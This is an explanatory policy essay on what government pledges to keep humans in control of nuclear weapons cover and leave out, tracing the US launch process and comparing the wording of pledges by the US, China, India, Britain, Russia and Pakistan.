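# What nuclear human-control pledges cover and leave out

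## From first warning to launch: the stages of a nuclear decision

A nuclear human-control pledge is a government's public promise to keep people in control of some part of the use of nuclear weapons. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, have all made one. India and Pakistan have issued similar statements, according to *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a survey of the texts by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. The wordings differ, and the states have not agreed on what the main terms mean in nuclear operations. How much a pledge covers depends on the steps that come before and after a leader's decision. These steps are best documented for the United States, and other nuclear states may arrange them differently.

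### Command and control, and the system that serves it

Writers often use "nuclear command and control" and "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) interchangeably, but the terms differ. Nuclear command and control covers authority and procedure, meaning who may give an order and how the order travels. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, defines it as the president's exercise of "authority and direction" over nuclear weapon operations through established command lines. NC3 consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links used to exercise that authority and to warn, direct and launch nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by the retired US lieutenant general Shanahan (2025), calls the first the "ways" and the second the "means". The Congressional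 Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 is made up of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems.

American doctrine divides the work into five functions. Force management covers the assignment, training and upkeep of the forces. Planning produces the plans for using nuclear weapons, which doctrine calls employment. Situation monitoring gathers information on threats and targets. Decision-making covers assessment and consultation about whether to use the weapons, and force direction carries out the decision. (Shanahan lists these as functions of command and control, while the Department of Defense lists them as functions of NC3, which suggests that the two are easily confused.) A state could keep a promise that only the president can order a launch while software took over more and more of the means of exercising that authority.

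### Detection and assessment

The first warning of a launch comes from infrared satellites, which watch the whole surface of the Earth and detect the heat plume of a large rocket engine almost as soon as it ignites. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study of American launch authority that draws on interviews with former officials, the satellites send their data to ground stations, which process it and pass the result to three headquarters: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Machines do nearly all the work between detecting the heat and reporting a launch.

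Radars detect a missile later, because it has to rise into their view. Those at five ground sites, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, have a range of about 3,000 miles. Knight-Boyle estimates that they first detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it was launched. The radars then track the missile in flight and estimate where it will land.

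Attack assessment is the judgement of whether a warning is real, how large the attack is and where it is heading. The Department of Defense divides the process into four steps. Surveillance collects the sensor data. Correlation combines the data with intelligence about possible hostile events. Warning checks whether the information is valid, using "automated displays" that officers confirm in voice calls to the sensor sites. In the last step, assessment, the NORAD commander uses the sensor information to judge how likely it is that North America is under attack. The procedure aims for two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, because a single fault is unlikely to affect both. The commander's assessment then goes to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

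Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe decades of rule-based systems in nuclear operations, from early warning to missile targeting. These systems follow if-then rules written by engineers. They perform reliably in conditions their designers foresaw and often badly in others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the record of a workshop held that February, reports that the United States already uses "classic AI" of this kind to fuse data from several command centers for early warning. Shanahan, writing a few months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. The two claims probably conflict less than they seem to, because the workshop counted rule-based software as AI and Shanahan appears to mean newer, learning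 systems. A pledge that mentions "AI" without defining it is ambiguous in the same way.

### The conference and the options

If the early-warning teams are confident enough, commanders open an emergency conference, a secure call that usually starts without the president. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that advisers first try to confirm what is happening, then bring in more senior people and, if necessary, the president. In a massive surprise attack, the officer in charge at the Pentagon command center or the commander of Strategic Command would probably bring in the president at once. The conference receives an assessment of the warning and the degree of confidence in it. Participants add intelligence, the state of any existing crisis and their own advice.

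When the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the officer at the Pentagon center convenes a second, more formal call, the nuclear decision conference, to select, authenticate and pass on an order. For this call, the president uses the "black book", a short list of prepared strike options that a military aide carries in the briefcase known as the nuclear football.

Officials develop those options long before a crisis. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more detailed instructions, and military planners choose targets and match weapons to them. Lawyers review the options, and planners keep updating them as targets appear or disappear.

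Engineers model how each target would respond to a nuclear explosion, and planners score a proposed strike by its damage expectancy. This is the probability that the weapon arrives multiplied by the probability that a weapon which does arrive causes the required damage. The probability of arrival is the product of the weapon system's reliability, its chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch, and its chance of getting through the defenses. With invented values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95 for those three factors and 0.9 for the probability of damage, damage expectancy is about 0.69. An option on a one-page menu therefore rests on many computed judgements that nobody can recheck in the time available.

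The president may also ask for an option that is not in the book. Former planners told Knight-Boyle that Strategic Command can build a small new option fairly quickly, though lawyers still give it an expedited review. The command could not put together a strike of hundreds of weapons against entirely new objectives during a crisis.

### Decision, order and launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service, in a separate paper on launch authority, says the president needs no one's agreement and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but according to the same paper, doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. At this stage, the president receives a briefing and a menu of options, and can choose to do nothing yet.

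The president then proves his identity to the command center with a code on a card called the "biscuit". This code does not unlock the weapons. The center turns the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that the center could have the message ready as little as one minute after the president gives the order, and the crews would receive it seconds later.

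People have to act again at the launch stage. Launch crews open locked safes, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. On a submarine, launch reportedly needs four officers, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives. Land-based missiles can launch in as little as two minutes. Five crews of two officers watch over each squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew enters the number of the strike plan, and the launch computers give the missiles their targets. The crews then turn their keys together at the set time. Two crews' "votes" are enough to launch, even if the other three crews refuse. No one can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

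Several people therefore handle the order after the president gives it, but their task is narrow. A crew checks that the message is authentic, and nobody in a launch center has the information to judge whether the warning behind it was real.

### The clock, and launch on warning

The Congressional Research Service estimates that a long-range missile would take about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. To launch its land-based missiles before an attack lands, the United States would have to complete every stage within that time. Sending the order takes one minute and the crews need two, which leaves about 27 minutes for a missile from Russia and 12 for one from a nearby submarine. Detection, assessment, the conference, and finding and briefing the president must all happen in the time that remains. Analysts cited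 by the service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of it. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six.

Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. American official texts often call this "launch under attack." The option exists because silos and command centers are at known locations, where an attacker can destroy them. Submarines at sea would probably survive, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so a president who waits can still retaliate. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* notes, no rule obliges the president to launch on a warning, and the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on this option.

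Critics of the option note that the United States received false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one would have started a nuclear war. Defenders answer that the president can always wait for better information, and that no president would be likely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack. Both sides accept that a president could wait, but they disagree about whether one would, given only a few minutes, a confident assessment and missiles that might be lost. Knight-Boyle adds that a president under that pressure might order a launch before radars had confirmed what the satellites detected.

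The short deadline applies only when leaders are responding to a warning of incoming missiles. The president can also start the process, for instance by considering first use in a regional war that is going badly. Leaders may then have days or weeks, and Kehler expects that officers at the command center would ask questions and call in advisers before doing anything. Intelligence reports and military advice replace the warning stages, and machines can shape these too. The later stages stay much the same.

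### In, on and out of the loop

Several pledges promise a "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association gives a definition of the phrase that dates from the same year as the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). A person is in the loop when a weapon needs "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A person is on the loop when the weapon picks and attacks targets by itself while someone watches and can stop it. A person is out of the loop when nobody can step in. For example, a warship's gun might fire only at targets that a sailor approves, fire by itself while a sailor holds a stop switch, or run with no one at the switch.

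The directive's categories are slightly different, because they count weapons with a human "on the loop" as autonomous. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). The 2023 revision expressly includes supervised weapons in that class, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

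The directive also does not require a person in the loop. It calls for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel who believed the policy required a human in every decision to fire, and says he was wrong. The text may change again, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, described in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive.

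For nuclear purposes, the directive's scope matters more than its phrasing. It covers weapons that select targets and apply force, but not unarmed, unmanned platforms. That definition fits the last stage of a nuclear launch fairly well, when planners have selected the targets, the president has authorized the strike, and crews turn the keys. It fits the earlier stages badly, because a satellite that reports a heat plume doesn't engage a target, and neither does a program that merges radar tracks or ranks strike options. At the assessment stage, having a person in the loop could mean that an officer must approve each warning before it moves up, that an officer merely reads the screen, or that the president can still disbelieve the result several steps later. The 2012 wording does not settle which of these counts, because it was not written for warning assessment.

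A government that promises human control may mean only the president's choice, the crews' actions as well, or every stage back to the first satellite signal.

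## Pledges limited to the decision, or to control in general

The narrowest pledges cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Others concern human control over nuclear weapons, or over weapons systems in general, without specifying any stage between warning and launch. Both kinds are usually one sentence long, so a single noun or verb can change how much of the process they cover.

### The Biden–Xi line of November 2024

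Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 but signed no joint text. Each government published its own summary of the meeting. According to the White House summary (2024), both men affirmed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the next sentence, they stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before.

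The Chinese readout contains the same nuclear clause. Its English version, *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), on the website of China's Ministry of Commerce, has no sentence about developing military AI prudently. That commitment appears only in the American account. According to an analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the nuclear clause's position in the last sentence of the main body of the Chinese readout may be a sign that China agreed reluctantly.

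In the Chinese-language version, by Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua, the clause ends a long sentence about AI governance, and its grammar allows two translations. The more natural one matches the English. In the other, the two sides uphold an existing decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons, which would cover the launch as well as the choice to use them. China's English version follows the first, narrower reading, so the difference probably matters little, but no joint text exists to settle which is correct.

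The clause requires human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its wording doesn't cover how a leader learns of an attack, who prepares the options, how the order travels or how crews carry it out. It also doesn't cover decisions to raise the alert level or to stop a nuclear exchange that has already begun. The clause has the advantage of excluding control by any machine without using the term "AI", so nobody has to settle whether an old rule-based program counts as AI. A readout is only a political record, and neither government took on a treaty obligation.

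### India's two statements

Vikram Misri, India's foreign secretary, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The Arms Control Association quotes this sentence in its survey of the pledges. Misri's wording is broader than the Biden–Xi line because putting missiles on alert, moving warheads to their launchers and choosing targets are all decisions regarding nuclear weapons, even if no weapon is ever used.

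India returned to the subject on 19 October 2026 in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Manish Tewari, a member of the Indian parliament, said that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and that India espouses "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as quoted in The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*. IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment into multilateral legal agreement* (2026) has "decisions" instead of "decision". News India Times (2026) wrote that India wanted "human-in-the-loop" control, but that phrase is the newspaper's and does not appear in its quotations from Tewari.

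The October wording is narrower than February's because it concerns only the decision to use the weapons, but it is also stricter. A decision "taken by humans" needs a person to make the choice, whereas a decision "under human control" could be a machine's choice that a person supervises and can reverse. The October wording is also less of a promise, because Tewari said what should happen, whereas Misri had said in February what will happen. In the same October speech, Tewari offered to turn India's commitments on no first use, and on non-use against states without nuclear weapons, into multilateral legal arrangements. According to The Tribune's report of the speech, he did not extend that offer to the principle of human decision.

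### Promises of control in general

The British promise is the oldest in this group. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the government promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The promise covers control of the weapons and does not mention any decision. "At all times" extends it to peacetime, storage and patrols. "Political" most naturally means control by ministers rather than officers or engineers.

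The sentence also includes the words "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". They strengthen the promise, since no future use of AI could excuse a loss of control. They also leave open the possibility that Britain will use AI in those systems, and set no limit on that use. A government could let software assess a warning of attack and still reasonably maintain that ministers controlled the weapons. Two months later Britain went further than the strategy, joining France and the United States in a promise that also covers informing and executing the decision.

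The Chinese government's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility". It also calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" to prevent "unauthorized actions". The sentence does not mention nuclear weapons, so it covers them only if they count as "relevant". The term "weapons systems" fits missiles and their launchers well, but it doesn't naturally fit a warning satellite or a program that ranks strike options, because neither is a weapon.

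In its national report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Russia said it ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". It also cited "strict oversight" by the country's highest military and political leaders. These quotations come from an unofficial machine translation quoted by the Arms Control Association, so fine distinctions between the English words may not exist in the Russian.

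"The field of nuclear weapons" is a broad phrase that could cover warning, planning, storage and launch. But humans could have a decisive role in the field as a whole without having one at every stage. If software assessed the warning and the president made the final choice, Russia could fairly call the human role decisive. The sentence is also in the present tense, so it describes what Russia does and contains no commitment about what Russia will do later.

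Pakistan's statement is even further from a promise. In a reply to the UN General Assembly's resolution on military AI, Pakistan observed that some states have committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", a principle that it "supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". The sentence does not mention Pakistan's own arsenal. In NPT usage, "nuclear-weapon states" means the five powers that the treaty recognizes, which do not include Pakistan, though Pakistan may have used the phrase loosely and meant to include itself. Pakistan has separately endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which covers more stages than the sentence in its reply.

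### The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC what they had agreed about military AI, according to a Reuters report that The Straits Times published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent called the technology "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. He said humans should always be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later described the shared position as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

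These formulations differ in scope. The first covers every military decision an AI system makes, and assumes that AI systems will make some. The others cover only "major" actions or operations. A nuclear strike would surely count as major, so Bessent's words cover nuclear use without mentioning it. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since a launch officer who turns a key and the person who passes on the message are both involved in the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

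The evidence that China made this commitment is thin. Voice of America (VOA) reported that no written statement from the talks contained it. Shortly after the summit, NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War With US* reported that Washington had yet to release any account of the meeting. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI at a press conference on 20 November, according to Frudd's (2026) Epoch Times report, *Bessent*.

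The Chinese account is more general than Bessent's. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations on right course* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi's remark is consistent with Bessent's account but concerns AI as a whole and does not single out military decisions.

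Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on the same day. The version in Global Times' *Full text* (2026) has four points, on reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war. The nuclear point repeats the old formula that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and announces a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It does not mention AI or human control. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) compares the versions the three governments published and finds that they differ mainly in the order of the names, so the omission does not come from one side's editing.

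Bessent's account is therefore one senior official's report of a conversation, and he said nothing that withdrew the 2024 line. That line is better evidence of what China has accepted, because both governments wrote down the same clause.

### Whether "the decision" is a moment or a process

The scope of the Biden–Xi line and India's October statement depends on what "the decision" includes. It could mean the moment when a leader, after a briefing, picks an option or chooses to wait. It could also mean the whole process leading to that choice, starting when someone judges a warning to be real.

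Suppose software classifies a warning as a genuine attack, estimates its size, ranks three strike options and recommends one. The president reads the recommendation and approves it. If the decision is only the moment of approval, a human controlled it and the pledge holds. If it includes the steps leading up to approval, the answer depends on what people could check and change before the recommendation reached the president. They might have examined the sensor data themselves and rewritten the options, or they might only have seen the result.

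The wording of the Lima pledge suggests that it covers only the moment of decision. "The decision" is singular and definite, and "to use nuclear weapons" ties it to one act. The 2022 promise by the three Western powers supports this reading, because it separates informing a decision and executing it from the decision itself. If "decision" already included informing, the extra word would have been unnecessary. American officials had made that promise two years before Lima and must have known that the line agreed with Xi was shorter. The inference is weaker for China, which took no part in the 2022 text and had no reason to adopt its vocabulary.

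Ordinary usage gives some support to reading a pledge about the decision as also covering the process that leads to it. People call a hiring decision unfair when someone rigged the shortlist, even if the manager then chose freely from it. The purpose of the pledge matters too. If the aim is to stop a machine from starting a nuclear war, protecting only the last few seconds does rather little, because a false assessment could lead a person to approve the same launch.

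Still, it is safer to assume that the 2024 pledge covers only the moment of decision. A government that used software to assess warnings or rank options could plausibly deny that it had broken the pledge, and other states would have no agreed text to contradict it. India's February statement is harder to read so narrowly. It refers to decisions in the plural and does not limit them to use, so it also covers choosing targets and changing alert levels. It might cover an assessment that an attack is under way, though many officials would call that a judgement of fact.

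Wordings that cover only the decision also leave open who must make it, which could be a president, a general or a submarine captain. In this group, only Britain and Russia indicate how senior that person must be. Britain uses the word "political", and Russia refers to the highest leadership, though its phrase describes oversight rather than the decision itself.

### Whether "control" requires an informed judgement

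In the formal sense, a person controls a launch if it cannot happen without their approval. A more demanding sense also requires that the person understand the grounds for the launch, have other options, and have time to refuse.

American launch crews authenticate an order but cannot judge the warning behind it, so they have only formal control. Nobody regards this as a failure, because judging the situation is the president's job. Formal control becomes a problem if it is all the president has too.

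There is a good argument that states meant control only in the formal sense. A president warned of incoming missiles has only minutes to decide and depends on computed results that nobody has time to recheck. If control required the leader to verify those results personally, the United States would have been in breach on the day of the Lima meeting, even without any new AI. Governments rarely make promises that their existing arrangements already break. The formal sense also gives a clearer test, because it depends only on whether a person approved the launch.

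The objection is that approval can become a habit. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a long record of correct recommendations encourages it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He was talking about military AI in general, but his reasoning applies more strongly to a nuclear warning, where there is less time and nobody has real cases to learn from. A leader who relied on machine recommendations could still approve every launch order but have less and less influence over what it contained.

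The drafters probably had neither sense in mind, and control is better understood as a matter of degree. It grows with time, understanding, and the number of real alternatives. The pledges set no minimum for any of these, though two contain words that suggest one. Russia's report includes "judgment", which a person who merely confirms a machine's choice does not exercise. Pakistan's reply includes "meaningful", which writers on autonomous weapons use to exclude rubber-stamping. Russia has objected to "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the phrase lacks a legal definition, although its own "decisive role" has no agreed definition either.

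The word "control" could also cover a system in which a machine acts first and a person can only veto the action. A person "on the loop" in this way has control in one ordinary sense, as a driver controls a car on cruise control. Biden and Xi probably did not have this in mind for nuclear weapons. India's October wording excludes such a system, since a person who fails to stop a launch has not taken the decision to launch.

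### Whether "ultimate responsibility" requires a human act

The Chinese white paper raises a separate difficulty, because a person can be responsible for something without doing it. A ship's captain, for example, answers for a collision that happens while he is asleep. Humans could likewise take "the ultimate responsibility" for a system that launched missiles by itself, provided that some commander had to answer for it afterwards. Such accountability would be of little use after a nuclear launch.

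The second half of the Chinese sentence goes further by putting weapons systems under human control, but the stated purpose of that control is to prevent unauthorized actions. That would cover theft, hacking, malfunction and a rogue officer. It might not cover a launch that followed a rule the leadership approved in peacetime, because the leadership would have authorized it. On this reading, the sentence guards against a machine exceeding its authority but does little to limit how much authority the machine is given.

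On a stricter reading, people are responsible only for what they could have affected. Nobody can then take responsibility for a launch they had no chance to prevent, so the sentence does imply a human act. That seems right, but the act might have come years earlier, when someone approved a design or a set of launch conditions. "Ultimate" makes this worse because it directs attention to the person at the far end of a chain and away from the person nearest the launch.

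Russia tied responsibility more closely to human decision-making in a comment on military AI that it sent to the United Nations in December 2024. In that comment, the human who decides to use force is responsible for the decision, which presupposes that a human decides. The sentence in China's white paper has no such link. The best defense of it is that Xi had already affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in 2024, and a reader can take the two statements together. However, that defense depends on Xi's statement and doesn't change what "ultimate responsibility" means.

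The differences between the pledges are easier to see when their literal wording is applied to two hypothetical arrangements. In one, software selects a strike and a leader approves it within seconds, without checking. In the other, a system launches by itself unless a person stops it.

| Key words | Unchecked approval of a strike that software chose | Launch unless a person stops it |
|---|---|---|
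| Biden–Xi, 2024: "human control over the decision" | Fits, if approval is control | Unclear, since a veto is a form of control |
| India, February 2026: decisions "under human control" | Fits, if approval is control | Unclear, for the same reason |
| India, October 2026: decision "taken by humans" | Fits, if approving is deciding | Conflicts |
| United Kingdom, 2022: "human political control" | Fits, if a political leader approves | Unclear, even if a political leader holds the veto |
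| China, 2025: "ultimate responsibility" and systems "under human control" | Fits | Fits, if someone authorized the arrangement beforehand |
| Russia, 2026: "judgment" in a "decisive role" | Hard to reconcile with "judgment" | Hard to reconcile with "decisive" |
| Pakistan: "meaningful human control" | Probably conflicts | Probably conflicts |
| Trump–Xi, 2026, as Bessent reported it | Fits, since a person is "involved" | Conflicts, if "autonomous" includes supervised systems, as it does for the Pentagon |

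The two wordings that look strictest in the table, Russia's and Pakistan's, are not firm undertakings about future conduct.

### The case for narrow wording, and the case against

Sullivan gave the main argument for the short sentence at his briefing in Lima. "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there," he said, according to the White House transcript. He was concerned about the long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He did not think anyone was about to give an AI control of nuclear weapons.

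There is some evidence that states accept narrow pledges more easily. China accepted the one-sentence nuclear agreement, but a reporter at the briefing told Sullivan that China had declined earlier that year to join the text from the South Korean summit, which also covers the steps that inform and execute a decision. Sullivan did not dispute this and referred the question of China's reasons to Beijing. He said the two sides had not had the nuclear agreement at their previous summit, a year before. This is a single case, and China may have objected to the South Korean summit itself or to other parts of its long document.

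A pledge limited to the decision also reveals no secrets, since it is already public in most nuclear states that a leader decides on nuclear use. A detailed pledge about warning or planning would invite questions about which sensors feed which software, how much confidence officers need before they call the president, and where a person could be bypassed. The answers would help anyone who wanted to deceive or attack the system. The narrower pledge also lets states keep useful automation, including the satellite processing they have relied on for decades.

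Critics can reply with Sullivan's own remark. If nobody was about to give a machine the decision, the pledge forbids something nobody planned and does not cover the earlier stages, where software is already used. It might do some harm if the public or other governments take it as an assurance about the whole process. The Arms Control Association holds that these commitments are meaningful first steps, but that a growing body of expert work has identified risks they do not fully address.

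The argument for starting small also depends on later steps. Sullivan said that he was "not projecting that there will be further steps". In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. The Shenzhen declaration promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, which could cover the subject but is not required to. Two years after Lima, the most that Washington has reported from China is an oral understanding that covers more kinds of military action but calls for less than human control.

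Secrecy is a reason to keep technical detail out of a pledge, but it does not explain why a pledge should cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government can promise human control at more stages without describing the equipment at any of them, as the United States, Britain and France did in one sentence in 2022.

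## Pledges that cover informing and executing the decision

Unlike narrower pledges, the 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France extends human control to informing and executing the decision. Other governments have since endorsed almost the same wording, and the United States has rewritten it several times.

### The sentence and its versions

In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that year's NPT review conference, the three governments promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". In January 2021, a US commission on AI had recommended a much narrower declaration, that only human beings can authorize nuclear use. The working paper never mentions AI, so the promise applies to any machine, including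 the old rule-based software that processes satellite data. The promise opens with the words "consistent with long-standing policy", which means the three governments thought they were already keeping it.

In the same paper, the governments say they have procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis", and that they keep their weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorized detonations. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) say that the statement about time and the promise of human control together suggest some restraint in adopting AI and a need for backup measures. That is a reasonable account of the purpose, but the governments did not say how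 much time is sufficient, and an American president warned of incoming missiles may have less than ten minutes.

The promise appears in a list of risk-reduction measures that the three governments hoped the whole conference would endorse. The 2022 conference ended without an agreed document, and so did the next one, on 22 May 2026, as Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The promise therefore remains an undertaking by three governments that the treaty's members as a whole have never adopted.

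In October 2022, the Biden administration included an American version of the pledge in its Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy. It replaced "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop", and "sovereign decisions" with decisions by the president to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

In February 2023, the United States published a preliminary version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles for other states to endorse. That version contained the words on human control and involvement, but the version launched in November did not. According to Su and colleagues, the United States removed them because its consultations with allies suggested that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". It is unclear from this explanation which part troubled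 the allies. American policy had probably not changed, since the United States endorsed the same words again ten months later. Still, the 58 states that had endorsed the declaration by November 2024 did not accept any principle on nuclear weapons by doing so.

The United States' next endorsement came in September 2024, at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul. The summit's *Blueprint for Action* repeats the 2022 wording, except that "We will maintain" became "it is especially crucial to maintain", which states a belief without specifying who must act on it. More than 60 countries endorsed the document, but only four of them have nuclear weapons: France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. China attended but did not endorse it. Pakistan gained the most from the new wording, because it could support human control over informing and executing the decision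 without making a promise about its own arsenal.

A month later, the Biden administration's framework for AI in national security barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from the loop in actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Unlike the other pledges, this was a rule that officials had to apply to particular projects. But it covers only AI, and a later president can withdraw it.

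It is less clear whether the declaration from the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, kept the line. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed it, and the United States and China did not, according to a Reuters report carried by Asia Financial. The report describes 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and testing and training. It does not mention nuclear weapons, but a short news story could easily leave out one clause. Whether the line was kept matters little for the states that first made the promise. Britain and France signed in A Coruña, but they had already made a firmer commitment in 2022.

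The most recent American pledge, in the national report to the 2026 review conference, is to retain a human in the loop "in all cases". The United States told delegates on 1 May that it had "recently released" the report. According to the Arms Control Association, France's report to the same conference refers to the 2022 commitment under the heading "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use".

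| Text | What humans must have | Over which actions | Whose decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK–French working paper, July 2022 | "human control and involvement" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "a human 'in the loop'" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | "decisions by the President to initiate and terminate" use |
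| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | "human control and involvement" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | "sovereign decisions", as in 2022 |
| Section 1638, US defense act, December 2024 | "positive human actions" | "in execution of" decisions | "decisions by the President with respect to the employment" of the weapons |
| US national report, 2026 | "a human 'in the loop'", "in all cases" | "informing and executing" | "the President's decisions to initiate or terminate" use |

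### Who judges what is "critical"

None of these governments has defined "critical" or named anyone to judge which actions qualify, so each decides for itself, probably in secret. Outsiders can still consider what a sensible test would be, and the choice of test greatly affects which actions count.

The most obvious test is necessity, which counts an action as critical if the leader could not be informed, or the order carried out, without it. This test works badly in a system with backups, because the more backups a government builds, the less its pledge covers. If either the infrared satellites or the radars could support an assessment alone, neither is strictly necessary, and software could run both without breaking the pledge. The same goes for the launch crews, since two of a squadron's five are enough to launch.

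A better test counts an action as critical if a mistake in it could change what the leader decides or what the forces do. This covers both kinds of sensor, and the backups no longer exclude anything from the pledge. But it covers too much, because a mistake in a weather forecast or a translated telephone call could also change a decision. The test therefore needs a threshold for how large or how likely the effect must be.

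Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a method that could supply the threshold, although they offer it as an alternative to human-in-the-loop pledges. They borrow it from the regulation of civil nuclear reactors. An analyst starts with an error, such as an AI system producing false data about a threat, and estimates the probability that each safeguard fails to catch it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the error gets through.

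Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system produces false threat data once in ten years, that automatic cross-checks miss it one time in 100, and that human operators miss what remains one time in 20. The error then reaches the leadership about once in 20,000 years (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 a year). Without the operators it would be once in 1,000 years, and without the automatic checks once in 200. A government could call an action critical if removing or corrupting it would raise the risk by more than some fixed factor, such as ten. By that test, both safeguards would be critical. In this example the automatic checks reduce the risk more than the operators do, so the human step is not always the more important one.

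I don't expect any government to adopt such a test soon. Saltini and Pan accept that the method handles human and organizational failures poorly, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. The multiplication also gives the wrong result if the safeguards share a weakness, for example if the operators read the same corrupted display that caused the automatic checks to fail.

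Judging actions one at a time also overlooks the combined effect of small tools. One program might translate intercepted messages, another rank satellite images for analysts to review, and a third summarize the day's reports. Few officials would call any of these critical, yet together they could determine what participants in an emergency conference believe about an enemy's intentions. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of Strategic Command, seemed to have this in mind when he called for research on "cascading effects of AI models" and on "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes", remarks that Saltini and Pan quote.

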